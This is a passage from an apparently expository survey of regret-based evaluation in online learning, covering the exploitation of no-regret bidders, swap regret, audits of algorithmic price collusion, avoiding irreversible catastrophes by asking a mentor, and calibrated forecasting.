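| Value of the item | Buyer bids until | Total paid | Buyer's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | day 800 | 100 | 0 |
| 1/2 | day 1,200 | 150 | 0 |
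| 1 | day 1,200 | 150 | 150 |
| **Total** | | **400** | **150** |

The seller collects 400 instead of 300. The buyer has no regret, because for each value it did at least as well as it would have by always bidding or never bidding. But a buyer who took the free items and then stopped would have gained 300.

With a longer list of possible bids, the seller can time the free and expensive periods so that the buyer takes the item every day but ends up with almost no net gain. The seller collects nearly the item's entire value to the buyer, 600 in this example. The same auction works for any distribution of values.

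These schemes rely on the buyer bidding more than the item is worth to it. A buyer that never overbids is safer, but it can still overpay if it is mean-based. In another of the paper's auctions, a bid of 1/2 always wins and costs 1/2, while a bid of 1/4 wins only after day 400 and costs 1/4. On days when the item is worth 1, the buyer learns to bid 1/2 and never switches to 1/4, so the seller earns 350.

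Braverman and colleagues also describe a no-regret algorithm that prevents this. When the item is worth 1/2, the buyer in the table would have done better to act as it does when the item is worth 1/4 and stop on day 800. The improved algorithm therefore adds "act as if the value were lower" to the list of experts. Against this buyer, the seller can earn at most a sublinear amount more than the best fixed price would bring in.

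Braverman and colleagues argue that continuing to pay 1 for something worth 1/2 is obviously foolish only to someone who knows the seller's plan, since the buyer can't tell whether the high prices will last. They also cite evidence that advertisers bidding on the search engine Bing behave largely as no-regret learners would.

### Earning more than the Stackelberg value

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, extend the question to any game between two players. They compare the opponent's earnings with its *Stackelberg value*, which is the most it can earn per round by announcing fixed probabilities for its moves and letting the learner choose the best reply. If $x$ stands for the opponent's probabilities, $b$ for the learner's action, and $u_O$ and $u_L$ for their payoffs, the Stackelberg value is

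$$V = \max_{x,\,b}\; u_O(x,b) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_L(x,b) \ge u_L(x,b') \;\text{ for every action } b'.$$

Under a mild condition on the game, the opponent can earn almost $V$ per round against any no-regret learner by using the same probabilities in every round. The learner then learns the best reply to those probabilities. To exploit the learner in a stronger sense, the opponent has to earn more than $V$ by changing its behaviour over time.

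Deng and colleagues give a game in which this is possible. In each cell below, the opponent's payoff comes first and the learner's second. (The paper has a number that shrinks in longer games in place of the 0.1.)

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the opponent loses 2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it earns 0 when the learner plays Left and at most 0 on average when the learner plays Right. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

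Now suppose the opponent plays Top for 5,000 rounds and then Bottom for 5,000. The table shows what each of the learner's actions would have earned so far, and how a learner that follows these totals would play.

| After round | Left | Middle | Right | Learner's action up to then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 500 | −5,000 | 0 | Left |
| 5,500 | 0 | −4,500 | 0 | Left |
| 10,000 | −4,500 | 0 | 0 | Right |

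The opponent earns 2 in each of the last 4,500 rounds, for a total of 9,000. Against Hedge, which shifts its probabilities gradually, it would earn about 7,850. Middle is the learner's best reply throughout the second half, but Middle's total has not yet made up for its losses in the first half. The learner ends with a total of 0, and no fixed action would have earned more, so it has no regret.

In a zero-sum game, an opponent can't exploit a learner that has no regret, because the opponent's gain beyond the value of the game is at most the learner's regret (*No Coin Left Behind*, 2026).

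*Mean-based algorithms* (2026) objects to the word "exploitable" and calls such algorithms "predictable" instead, since the learner in this example doesn't suffer linear regret. The opponent's gain also needn't hurt the learner, which would still have earned 0 here if the opponent had committed to playing Top and Bottom equally often. The objection is less convincing for the auction, where the seller's full scheme leaves the buyer with almost nothing.

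Finding the most profitable way to steer a mean-based learner can also be hard. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) reports that the problem is NP-hard in general, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. But an opponent may not need the best plan. Playing Top and then Bottom works against every mean-based learner if the opponent knows the learner's payoffs.

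### Swap regret

The learner in this game has good reason to regret its play, because the opponent played Bottom whenever the learner played Right, and Middle would have earned 1 more each time. External regret does not capture this because it replaces every action with Middle, including those in the first half, where Middle would have lost 5,000.

*Swap regret* lets the replacement depend on the action:

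$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\ell_t(a_t) - \ell_t(\pi(a_t))\big),$$

where $\pi$ is a rule that assigns a replacement to each action, possibly the action itself. External regret considers only rules that assign the same replacement to all actions, so it never exceeds swap regret. In the example, the best rule replaces Right with Middle and leaves the other actions alone. The learner's swap regret is therefore 4,500.

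With only two actions, low external regret implies low swap regret. Swap regret adds only one rule to the comparison, which exchanges the two actions, and the gain from that rule is the sum of the gains from always playing one action and always playing the other. That is why the example needs three actions. Swap regret also doesn't help against tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma because, like external regret, it takes the opponent's moves as given.

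If all players have vanishing swap regret, their play approaches a *correlated equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of moves at random and privately tells each player its own move, and no player can gain by deviating from that recommendation. Suppose the mediator picks a past round at random and tells each player the move it made in that round. A player who could gain by replacing one recommended move with another would have swap regret.

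Low external regret leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, which rules out gains only from switching to one fixed action. Hartline illustrates the difference with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a tie scores -6 for both players, a win scores 1 and a loss scores -1. Suppose two players take turns winning, with the winner playing scissors and the loser playing paper. Each averages 0, and no fixed move would average more. But whenever a player plays paper, the opponent plays scissors, so replacing paper with rock would turn each of that player's losses into a win. The player therefore has no external regret, but its swap regret grows by 1 per round on average.

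### Why it caps the opponent

Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent can't earn more than $VT$ plus a sublinear amount against a learner with no swap regret. The idea is to look separately at the rounds in which the learner took each action:

1. For each action $b$, let $x_b$ be the opponent's average behaviour in the rounds where the learner played $b$.
2. If $b$ isn't a best reply to $x_b$, the learner would have gained by replacing it. With little swap regret, it can have played such actions in only a small share of the rounds.
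3. In the other rounds, $b$ is a best reply to $x_b$. The opponent could have committed to $x_b$ and received the same reply, so by the definition of $V$ it averaged at most $V$ in those rounds.

This cap may take effect slowly. Hartline gives a game in which the opponent earns 1 only if it plays Up and the learner plays Left. Against Up, the learner earns 0 from Left and a small amount $\varepsilon$ from Right, and all other payoffs are zero. The Stackelberg value is 0, because the learner prefers Right whenever the opponent might play Up. But the learner loses only $\varepsilon$ by playing Left against Up, so if its swap regret is $r$ per round, the opponent can earn as much as $r/\varepsilon$ per round. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, a swap regret of only 0.005 per round may let the opponent earn 0.5 per round.

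Blum and Mansour showed how to get low swap regret by running $K$ copies of an algorithm such as Hedge, with each copy responsible for one action:

1. Each copy recommends probabilities for the $K$ actions.
2. The learner finds probabilities $p$ that remain the same if it first picks a copy according to $p$ and then follows that copy's recommendation.
3. It draws its action from $p$.
4. The copy responsible for action $a$ receives the losses of all actions, multiplied by $p(a)$.

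Step 2 ensures that the rounds in which the learner takes action $a$ are, on average, the rounds that count for copy $a$. The copy has low external regret, so no single replacement for $a$ would have done much better in those rounds.

Hartline gives a bound of $2\sqrt{TK\ln K}$ for this method. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, that is about 960, compared with about 303 for Hedge's external regret with the same loose constant. The learner also has to keep $K^2$ weights instead of $K$ and solve a system of equations each round. This is easy with ten actions. With a million actions, the learner would need a trillion weights, and the regret bound would be a thousand times Hedge's.

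### Should a player always minimise swap regret?

A learner that limits its opponent's payoff may still earn less than it could. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, consider a learner that knows its own payoffs but not its opponent's. The learner commits to an algorithm, and the opponent responds with the sequence of moves that maximises its own payoff. One algorithm *dominates* another if it earns the learner at least as much per round in the long run for all possible opponent payoffs, and more for some. An algorithm is *Pareto-optimal* if no other algorithm dominates it.

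The paper describes each algorithm by its *menu*, the set of long-run patterns of joint play that an opponent can bring about. The opponent picks the pattern it likes best. Except in some degenerate games, all algorithms with no swap regret have the same menu. The menu of every no-regret algorithm contains this shared menu.

Hedge's menu can contain extra patterns that hurt the learner. In one of the paper's games, the opponent says yes or no. The learner's action A always earns 0, B earns 1/3 after a yes and loses 1/6 after a no, and C earns 1/2 after a yes and loses 1/2 after a no. Suppose the opponent says yes slightly more than two-thirds of the time for 6,000 rounds. C then has the highest total, and Hedge earns about 1,000 by playing it. If the opponent says no for the next 6,000 rounds, Hedge moves to B and loses about 1,000. It ends near 0, the learner's maximin value, but would have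 avoided that loss by playing A every time it played B.

Removing a pattern like this from the menu can't hurt the learner, because a no-regret learner gets at least its maximin value from whatever the opponent picks instead. Against some opponents, it gets more. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues use this idea to prove that Hedge and many related algorithms are dominated in some games. They also prove that every algorithm with no swap regret is Pareto-optimal.

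This is a good argument against using Hedge in such games, but it doesn't show that swap regret is the best measure. There are infinitely many Pareto-optimal algorithms, and the one that dominates Hedge often has swap regret itself. Even an algorithm that ignores the opponent and always plays the learner's part in the learner's favourite outcome is Pareto-optimal. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also cite work on contracts where both sides gain if the learner uses an algorithm that the other side can manipulate.

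A learner can use what it knows about its likely opponents. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) presents no-regret algorithms suited to a known distribution of opponents, with a no-swap-regret algorithm as a fallback.

In experiments in *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms* (2026), players who switched from a no-regret algorithm to a no-swap-regret one usually earned less, while their opponents usually earned more. These opponents were running algorithms of their own rather than plans designed to exploit the learner. Part of the difference may come from the learning rate, because Blum and Mansour's method divides the losses among its copies, so each copy learns more slowly. Raising the learning rate to compensate gave promising results.

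How well low swap regret protects a learner also depends on the type of game. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) proves that, in a wider class of games, keeping a stronger measure called *profile swap regret* low prevents manipulation and ensures Pareto-optimality. Hartline notes that games with private information or several moves per round need stronger conditions of this kind.

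An opponent may be able to exploit several learners even if each has no swap regret. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sellers whose pricing algorithms face the owner of an online marketplace. The owner may gain by changing its behaviour over time. The sellers could prevent this by sharing secret random numbers and acting as one player, but competitors may not trust each other, and regulators often restrict what they can share.

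Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that protect the sellers without shared randomness, provided all the sellers take part. These algorithms compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, which can take impractically long in large games. The researchers also prove that, if computing equilibria is as hard as is widely assumed, no fast method can guarantee both low external regret and this joint protection in every game.

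### Can regret reveal price collusion?

Under competition law, regulators usually look for an explicit agreement to keep prices high, but pricing algorithms can keep them high without one. Hartline describes simulations by Calvano and colleagues in which algorithms learned to respond to each other's price cuts by cutting their own prices. Nobody had programmed them to do this, so a regulator who read the code would have found no sign of an intention to collude.

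In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), Hartline, Long and Zhang propose auditing sellers' prices for swap regret, which they call *calibrated regret*. A seller passes if it could not have earned much more by replacing any of its prices with another. Any seller can meet this standard without help from its competitors, and the regulator doesn't need to see the seller's code. If all sellers meet it, their prices are competitive in the sense that they form an equilibrium of a single round.

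The regulator usually doesn't know a seller's costs, so the audit uses the costs that make the seller's regret look smallest. The audit also needs a lot of data. Suppose there are ten possible prices up to a maximum of 1, and the seller tries each at least 5 per cent of the time. To pass sellers with a regret of at most 0.05 per round and fail those above 0.1, with 95 per cent confidence, the audit needs on the order of 85 million rounds, ignoring a constant factor.

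Vanishing external regret would be an easier standard to meet than vanishing swap regret, but *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that two sellers can both meet it while charging above competitive prices. They can't do this if both have vanishing swap regret.

The result doesn't hold if only one seller meets the standard. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies a market where one seller uses a no-regret algorithm and a rival then chooses prices to maximise its own profit. The rival can choose its prices at random, without reacting to anything the learning seller does, so it makes no threats. Both sellers still earn a substantial share of what a monopolist would.

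Suppose, for example, that production costs nothing, each customer buys from the cheaper seller, and nobody will pay more than 1. In 37 per cent of rounds, the rival charges 1. In the rest, it draws a price between 0.37 and 1, distributed so that a competitor charging $p$ undercuts it with probability $0.37/p$ across all rounds. The learning seller then earns about 0.37 per round at any price in this range, and the rival can adjust its prices slightly so that the learner earns most by charging the highest prices.

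Once the learning seller settles on a price just below 1, the rival makes the sale in 63 per cent of rounds at an average price of 0.58, so it also earns about 0.37 per round. Customers pay 0.74 on average, although competition would have brought the price close to zero. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues report numerical evidence for the same figure, expressed as a share of the monopoly price.

The learning seller may have no swap regret. If so, the rival can't earn more than its Stackelberg value, but that value is already 0.37 per round in this market, and the limit doesn't protect customers.

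Hartline, Wang and Zhang reply that the audit would catch the rival. Against a competitor who charges almost 1, the rival could have charged slightly less and earned nearly 1 per round, so its regret is about 0.63 per round. This is a good answer if the regulator audits every seller. But the rival would be wrong to undercut the learning seller, which would respond by lowering its price. The audit penalises a strategy that is profitable only because of how the competitor reacts. It could also penalise a seller who charges too much out of ignorance, since Hartline points out that an outsider can't tell the two cases apart.

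The audit can also miss high prices. In a simulation Hartline describes, learning algorithms settled on prices that would have been competitive if the sellers' costs had been higher, and the algorithms passed the audit because the auditor didn't know the true costs.

Low swap regret isn't always necessary for competitive prices, either. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that two sellers who both use mean-based no-regret algorithms, such as Hedge, reach the competitive price in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. Being mean-based makes Hedge easy to exploit, but it doesn't harm customers in this market as long as neither seller tries to exploit the other.

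## Is low regret enough when mistakes cannot be undone?

Suppose a learner makes 100 serious errors in 10,000 rounds, and the best fixed action would have made none. Its regret is only 1 per cent per round. But if each error has a 10 per cent chance of being fatal, the learner's chance of surviving all of them is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003 per cent.

Over a longer game, a learner's average regret can fall even as its chance of survival shrinks. If each error has an independent 10 per cent chance of being fatal and the number of errors grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the learner has a 35 per cent chance of surviving the 10 errors in its first 100 rounds. After a million rounds, its regret per round is a hundred times smaller, but it has made 1,000 errors and is almost certainly dead.

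How much it matters that mistakes can't be undone depends on whether one mistake ends the whole process. In a medical trial with 10,000 patients, one death doesn't end the trial, so it makes sense to count total deaths. An aircraft can crash only once, so its chance of a safe flight is the product of its chances of getting through each stage safely, and good flying later can't make up for a crash.

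Giving a crash a very large loss doesn't solve the problem, because Hedge's regret bound is proportional to the largest possible loss. If a crash counts as 1, the bound for ten experts and 10,000 rounds allows 107 more crashes than the best expert has, and no learner can guarantee fewer than about 77 more. Assigning a loss of 1 to every round after the crash doesn't solve it either. Those rounds would not add to external regret, and no learner can keep policy regret low against an adversary that penalizes a wrong first move in every later round.

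### Environments that allow recovery

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes the difficulty as a choice between Heaven and Hell. One action leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward, and the learner cannot tell which is which. Caution does not help, because an untried action may be the one leading to Heaven.

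Learning theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming that the learner can recover from any mistake. Some assume that the learner returns to its starting point at regular intervals, and others that it can get from any state to any other. A less obvious method is to judge the learner only by its actions in the states it reached. A learner that gets permanently stuck where all actions are equally bad then counts as successful.

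Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, ask how far a learner must be able to recover from its mistakes. Their learner has a list of possible environments, which may be infinite and includes the real one. Rewards may depend on everything the learner has done so far. The learner aims for the best possible average reward in the long run, so early losses don't count as long as it can still reach that average.

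They call an environment *recoverable* if the best long-run average is still within reach after any finite series of actions, and *value-stable* if recovery is also fast. Fast means that after $k$ rounds of bad play, a player who learns how the environment works can catch up with someone who played well from the start, except for a loss that grows more slowly than $k$.

Suppose a learner in a building earns 1 per round on the ground floor and nothing on any other floor. Going down takes one round per floor, so a learner that has climbed 1,000 floors earns nothing for another 1,000 rounds on the way back. This building is recoverable but not value-stable. A lift that reaches the ground floor from any floor in one round would make it value-stable.

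If every environment on the list is value-stable, some learner achieves the best long-run average in whichever one is real. It acts as if one environment were the real one and occasionally tests another that might allow a higher average. Because recovery is fast, these tests hardly affect the average. If the environments are only recoverable, Ryabko and Hutter guarantee only that the average repeatedly comes close to the best value, and it may drop in between.

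They also show that slow recovery can make the full goal impossible. In their example, action A always gives a reward of 1. In one environment, action B never gives a reward. In each of the others, B gives a reward of 2, but only after the learner has taken A some minimum number of times and then taken B more times in a row than it has ever taken A. The minimum differs between environments, so a failed early test doesn't prove that B is worthless. After 1,000 rounds of A, a test of B takes 1,001 rounds without reward and cuts the average to about one half. If the learner keeps testing, its average will therefore keep falling to about one half in the environment where B is worthless, but if it stops, it will miss an average of 2 in some other environment.

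For environments with traps, Ryabko and Hutter propose a weaker target, the average reward that a player could still secure after the worst possible start. A learner can reach this target under a similar condition on the speed of recovery. But in the choice between Heaven and Hell, the target is the reward in Hell, so any learner meets it.

### Multiplying the chances and asking for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give the learner a source of information other than trial and error. In each round it sees a situation $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. If the mentor's rule is $\pi$, the learner's regret is

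$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

which is the mentor's chance of getting through the whole game minus the learner's. The learner never sees the payoffs, since in practice people observe whether a crash happened and not how likely it was.

The goal is for $R_T$ itself, not just $R_T/T$, to approach zero as the planned length of the game, $T$, grows. The share of rounds in which the learner asks for help should also approach zero. Both are possible only if the learner is more careful in longer games, so its settings depend on $T$.

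To learn anything from the mentor's answers, the learner must be able to apply them elsewhere. Plaut and colleagues assume that an action the mentor chose in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one:

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

Even with this assumption, the goal is impossible in general. If the learner asks the mentor for help in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe where the mentor would have been perfectly safe.

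The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and the learner can't use the mentor's answer in one section to work out which action is safe in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds, 1,000 questions to the mentor and $L = 1$. The learner has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it makes about 450,000 errors. Each error has an average danger of 1 in 40,000, but the learner's chance of surviving them all is about 0.001 per cent.

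The positive result requires the mentor's rule to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary online learning. An example is the class of rules that say "brake if the reading is above some threshold", provided that the adversary can't concentrate the readings too narrowly. The algorithm then works like this:

1. A version of Hedge, with the rules in the class as its experts, proposes an action.
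2. The learner checks whether the mentor has taken that action in a similar situation, using the answers it collected when it asked about unfamiliar ones.
3. If so, the learner takes the proposed action. If not, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor does.
4. The learner also asks at random moments and uses those answers to update Hedge's weights.

Hedge limits the number of errors, and the check for similar situations limits the chance that each one is fatal. Both limits matter. A learner that makes a hundred errors will almost certainly not survive if each has a 10 per cent chance of being fatal, but it has a 99 per cent chance of surviving if that chance is 0.01 per cent.

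If one number describes each situation, the regret is of order $T^{-1/3}$ and the number of questions is of order $T^{5/6}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, over a million rounds this gives an extra risk of catastrophe of 1 per cent compared with the mentor, with 100,000 questions. The guarantee is very weak if each situation takes ten numbers to describe, because the corresponding formulas then give an extra risk of about 52 per cent, with 720,000 questions.

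Plaut and colleagues prove the same bound when they add up the chances of catastrophe in each round instead of multiplying the chances of survival. This is unsurprising because the chance of at least one catastrophe is never more than that sum. A defender of regret can therefore keep the sum, as long as the losses are chances of catastrophe and their total stays close to zero. The mistake in the opening example was to divide the total by the number of rounds.

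The learner in this first paper only has to stay safe, so a car could do well by never leaving the garage. In the 2025 sequel, Plaut and colleagues also require the learner to earn rewards. They start the learner and the mentor in the same state, let each one's actions affect its own later states, and compare their total rewards. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the learner reaches Hell, the learner's regret is $T-1$.

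The same approach still works. If the learner's total extra chance of ending up in a worse state than the mentor is $r$, it loses at most about $rT$ in rewards. Since $r$ shrinks to zero as games get longer, regret grows more slowly than $T$. When one number describes each situation, both the regret and the number of questions are of order $T^{3/4}$, or about 32,000 in a million rounds. With ten numbers, both are over 500,000. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only a finite number of states, so a learner could eventually ask about every one.

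This is a limited answer to the problem of traps. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it has to judge perfectly how similar two situations are. The measure also compares the learner with its mentor, so if the mentor is likely to crash, the learner can crash too and still have low regret.

A mentor may also be unavailable or too expensive. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. The learner acts cautiously when a situation looks unfamiliar, and its expected regret is sublinear if the situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. This approach suits problems where doing nothing is safe, as it is for a trader who can stay out of the market but not for a pilot in mid-air.

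### Guaranteed revenue when stock runs out

Some irreversible decisions are routine. A shop that sells its last coat can't offer it to the next customer, who might have paid more. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation Against an Adaptive Adversary* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies firms in this position. In each period, an adversary looks at the remaining stock and picks from a list of possible requests. The firm sees the request and decides how much stock to use on it.

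Researchers usually judge such firms by the competitive ratio, which here is the firm's revenue divided by the most it could have earned with full foresight. Proposition 3 shows that this measure fails if requests depend on the remaining stock. Suppose a firm has one coat to sell and two customers. The first offers 0.01. If the firm sells, the second customer offers 1; otherwise the second offers nothing.

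Selling at once earns the firm 0.01, the most any policy can earn against this adversary. But the firm's ratio is only 0.01, because the benchmark is calculated from the offers as they came, 0.01 and then 1, as if the firm could have waited for the 1. The benchmark in external regret has the same fault. Refusing the first offer gives a ratio of zero, and randomising can't raise the ratio above 0.01 either. Shrinking the first offer can bring the best possible ratio as close to zero as one likes.

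Proposition 4 concerns the regret of a firm with 100 units of stock and 101 periods, with one request in each period. The first request uses all 100 units and brings in nothing, and each later request uses one unit and brings in 1. A firm that accepts the first request earns nothing afterwards, while a firm that refuses it earns 100. If the stock and the number of periods increase together, the loss from accepting the first request grows in proportion to the number of periods.

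Many regret guarantees for problems with changing states assume that a learner can switch to a better policy at any time and recover most of what it has missed. The proposition shows that no such assumption can hold for all problems of this type. Low regret is still possible, since a firm that can see the first request pays nothing can refuse it.

Wang and colleagues instead choose the policy with the highest *guaranteed revenue*, which is its expected revenue against the worst adversary for that policy. In small problems they can calculate it exactly by working backwards from the last period. If $V_h(s)$ is the most that a firm with stock $s$ can guarantee from period $h$ on, then

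$$V_h(s) = \min_{b}\max_{a}\big\{r_h(s,a,b) + \mathbb{E}[V_{h+1}(s')]\big\},$$

where $b$ is the request, $a$ the firm's response, $r_h$ the expected revenue in that period and $s'$ the stock left afterwards. For larger problems they train neural networks, one set for the firm and another for the adversary.

They test this on two tasks. In one, a shop decides which products to show each customer, and in the other, a firm divides its capacity among different jobs. They compare the results with those of a standard rule for each task, inventory balancing for the shop and dual mirror descent for the firm.

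| Test | Highest possible guarantee | Exact method | Neural networks | Standard rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, small | 41.25 | 41.21 | 40.22 | 38.57 |
| Jobs, small | 20.00 | 19.99 | 19.79 | 15.00 |
| Shop, large | not computed | not used | 6.43 | 6.22 |
| Jobs, large | not computed | not used | 205.3 | 121.0 |

The figures for the small tests are exact worst cases. The figures for the large tests are average revenues against five adversaries, each trained to exploit the policy being tested, and a better adversary might reduce them.

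The standard rules lose revenue because they use up the wrong stock first. In the small shop, inventory balancing begins by offering only the scarce, expensive product. The adversary first sends customers who would have preferred the cheap one, and later those who want the expensive one. By the start of the sixth of nine periods, 7 per cent of the scarce product is left, compared with 21 per cent under the neural policy, which offers both products from the start.

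On fixed sequences of requests, where nobody is reacting to the firm, the new policies had the higher competitive ratio in five of six comparisons, so protection against an adversary usually did not reduce performance. The exception was the large jobs test, where the new policies had a ratio of 0.41, against 0.45 for the standard rule.

Guaranteed revenue is worst-case total loss with the sign reversed. Worst-case loss was useless in the bit-guessing game because every learner had a bad worst case, but it is useful here because the firm knows its stock, its prices and which requests are possible, so different policies have different worst cases. If the adversary in the example with one coat could make any offer, it would offer zero both times, and every policy would guarantee zero revenue. The measure's usefulness therefore depends on the list of possible requests, which Wang and colleagues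 suggest narrowing with past data or forecasts.

### Stability in control engineering

Control engineers also work with systems that can fail permanently, and they don't usually measure regret. *Regret Analysis* (Gibson and Acharya, 2025) compares online learning with *adaptive control*, in which a controller adjusts its own settings while it runs an aircraft or a machine. Engineers normally want to prove that every quantity in the system stays within bounds, and that the gap between the system's behaviour and the desired behaviour shrinks to zero, or at least to a small range.

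Early adaptive controllers relied on rules of thumb. Researchers learned the importance of such proofs after an experimental X-15 aircraft using one of these controllers crashed in 1967, and several decades of work on robust methods followed.

Learning theorists often assume that inputs stay within bounds. This is reasonable for a weather forecaster, whose predictions don't change the weather. But when a controller flies an aircraft, its settings affect the aircraft's next position and speed, which are the controller's next inputs. Gibson and Acharya therefore call the assumption a "non starter" in control.

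In one important case, low regret does imply that the error disappears. Suppose the loss is the squared error, some fixed setting would have had no error, and the learner's regret never exceeds a constant $C$. The learner's squared errors then add up to at most $C$ however long it runs, so they must shrink to zero.

Gibson and Acharya prove a result of this kind for a learner that predicts a number from known inputs. Its step size depends on the size of the current input and doesn't shrink over time, unlike those in most regret proofs. After each round, the squared distance between the learner's settings and the correct ones falls by at least a fixed fraction of the squared prediction error. Since that distance can't fall below zero, the total squared error is limited. For example, if the inputs have length at most 1, the initial settings are 3 away from the correct ones and both constants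 in the step size are 1, the squared errors add up to at most 18, so the error can exceed 0.1 in at most 1,800 rounds, however long the learner runs.

Regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ isn't enough, because it doesn't guarantee that the errors die out. A learner with an error of 1 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and no error otherwise, would have regret of about $\sqrt{T}$. The errors could even grow without limit. If the squared error is $k$ in round $k^4$ (so 2 in round 16 and 3 in round 81) and zero in all other rounds, the total after a million rounds is only 496, while $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000.

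The argument also fails if even the best fixed setting has some error in every round, for example because of wind gusts. Bounded regret then means only that the learner does about as well in total as that setting. When the disturbances are limited in size, Gibson and Acharya prove that a modified learner's settings and errors stay within bounds, but not that the errors vanish.

Low regret isn't enough even if each controller is judged on the situations its own actions lead to. Suppose the best controller has a squared deviation from its course of 1 in each of 10,000 rounds. A learner with a regret of 100 has a total squared deviation of at most 10,100, so it can't keep drifting further off course for long. But it could match the best controller in every round except one and have a squared deviation of 101 in that round. It would then be about ten times as far off course as usual, which might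 be enough to hit a mountain.

Gibson and Acharya also doubt that engineers should deploy controllers designed for low regret. A common design adds random movements to learn how the system responds and shrinks them over time, with a variance proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$. Few people would want an aircraft to experiment like this in flight. Gibson and Acharya suggest a separate learning phase with as much exploration as possible, followed by a control phase with none.

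This makes sense if mistakes during the learning phase do little harm and the system stays the same afterwards. Plaut and colleagues object to relying on training in a safe laboratory, because a sufficiently general learner will eventually meet situations that the laboratory didn't contain.

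## Is regret the right test for a forecaster?

The learners discussed so far chose actions, and whoever ran them could say how much each action lost. A weather forecaster only publishes a probability. Other people act on it, and the forecaster usually doesn't know what they stand to lose.

Statisticians normally judge forecasts with a *proper scoring rule*, a loss formula under which someone who believes the chance of rain is 30 per cent does best on average by saying so. The most common is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. Regret is then the forecaster's total score minus the total score of the best constant forecast, which is the share of rainy days over the whole period (the *base rate*).

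### One forecast, two users

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) shows that a forecaster can have negative regret under the Brier score and still harm someone who trusts the forecasts. Suppose it rains on 50 of 100 days. Each day the forecaster announces either a 0 or a 100 per cent chance of rain, and is right on 40 of the rainy days and 40 of the dry ones. The total Brier score is 20, while a constant forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 25, so the regret is −5.

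A photographer decides each day whether to work indoors or outdoors and loses 1 for each wrong choice, so the decision changes at a probability of 50 per cent. The photographer loses 20 by following the forecasts and would have lost 50 by following the base rate.

A farmer can cover a crop at a cost of 0.1 and loses 1 if it rains on the uncovered crop, so covering is worthwhile whenever the chance of rain is above 10 per cent. A farmer who follows the forecasts spends 5 covering the crop on 50 days and loses another 10 to rain on the 10 days that the forecaster wrongly called dry, for a total of 15. A farmer who knew only the base rate would have covered the crop on all 100 days and lost 10.

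With these forecasts, anyone with a threshold below 20 per cent or above 80 per cent would have done better to use the base rate. Choosing another scoring rule doesn't solve the problem, because for any bounded proper rule, Kleinberg and colleagues construct forecasts that have no regret under that rule but linear regret under another.

### Calibration

The farmer lost money because it rained on 20 per cent of the days when the forecast was 0 per cent. If the forecaster had said 20 and 80 per cent instead of 0 and 100, the farmer would have covered the crop every day, the photographer would have acted as before, and the Brier score would have fallen to 16. Those forecasts are *calibrated*, because it rained on 20 per cent of the days with a 20 per cent forecast and on 80 per cent of the days with an 80 per cent forecast.

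If the forecaster announced $p$ on $n_p$ days and it rained on $m_p$ of them, the calibration error is

$$\text{Cal} = \sum_p |p\,n_p - m_p|.$$

It is 20 for the original forecasts and 0 for the corrected ones. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a user whose payoffs lie between −1 and 1 can't have regret above four times the calibration error. For example, if it rains on about 20 per cent of the days with a 20 per cent forecast, the best action for a 20 per cent chance of rain does nearly as well on those days as the best single action. The same bound holds for swap regret.

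Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), proved that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence, even if an adversary chooses the weather. Randomising is essential, as it was in the bit-guessing game. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a short proof:

1. The forecaster uses only the forecasts $0, 1/k, 2/k, \dots, 1$.
2. Suppose the adversary had to reveal its plan, which may involve chance. The forecaster could then work out the probability of rain each day and round it to the nearest allowed forecast. Over many days these forecasts would be calibrated, apart from a small rounding error.
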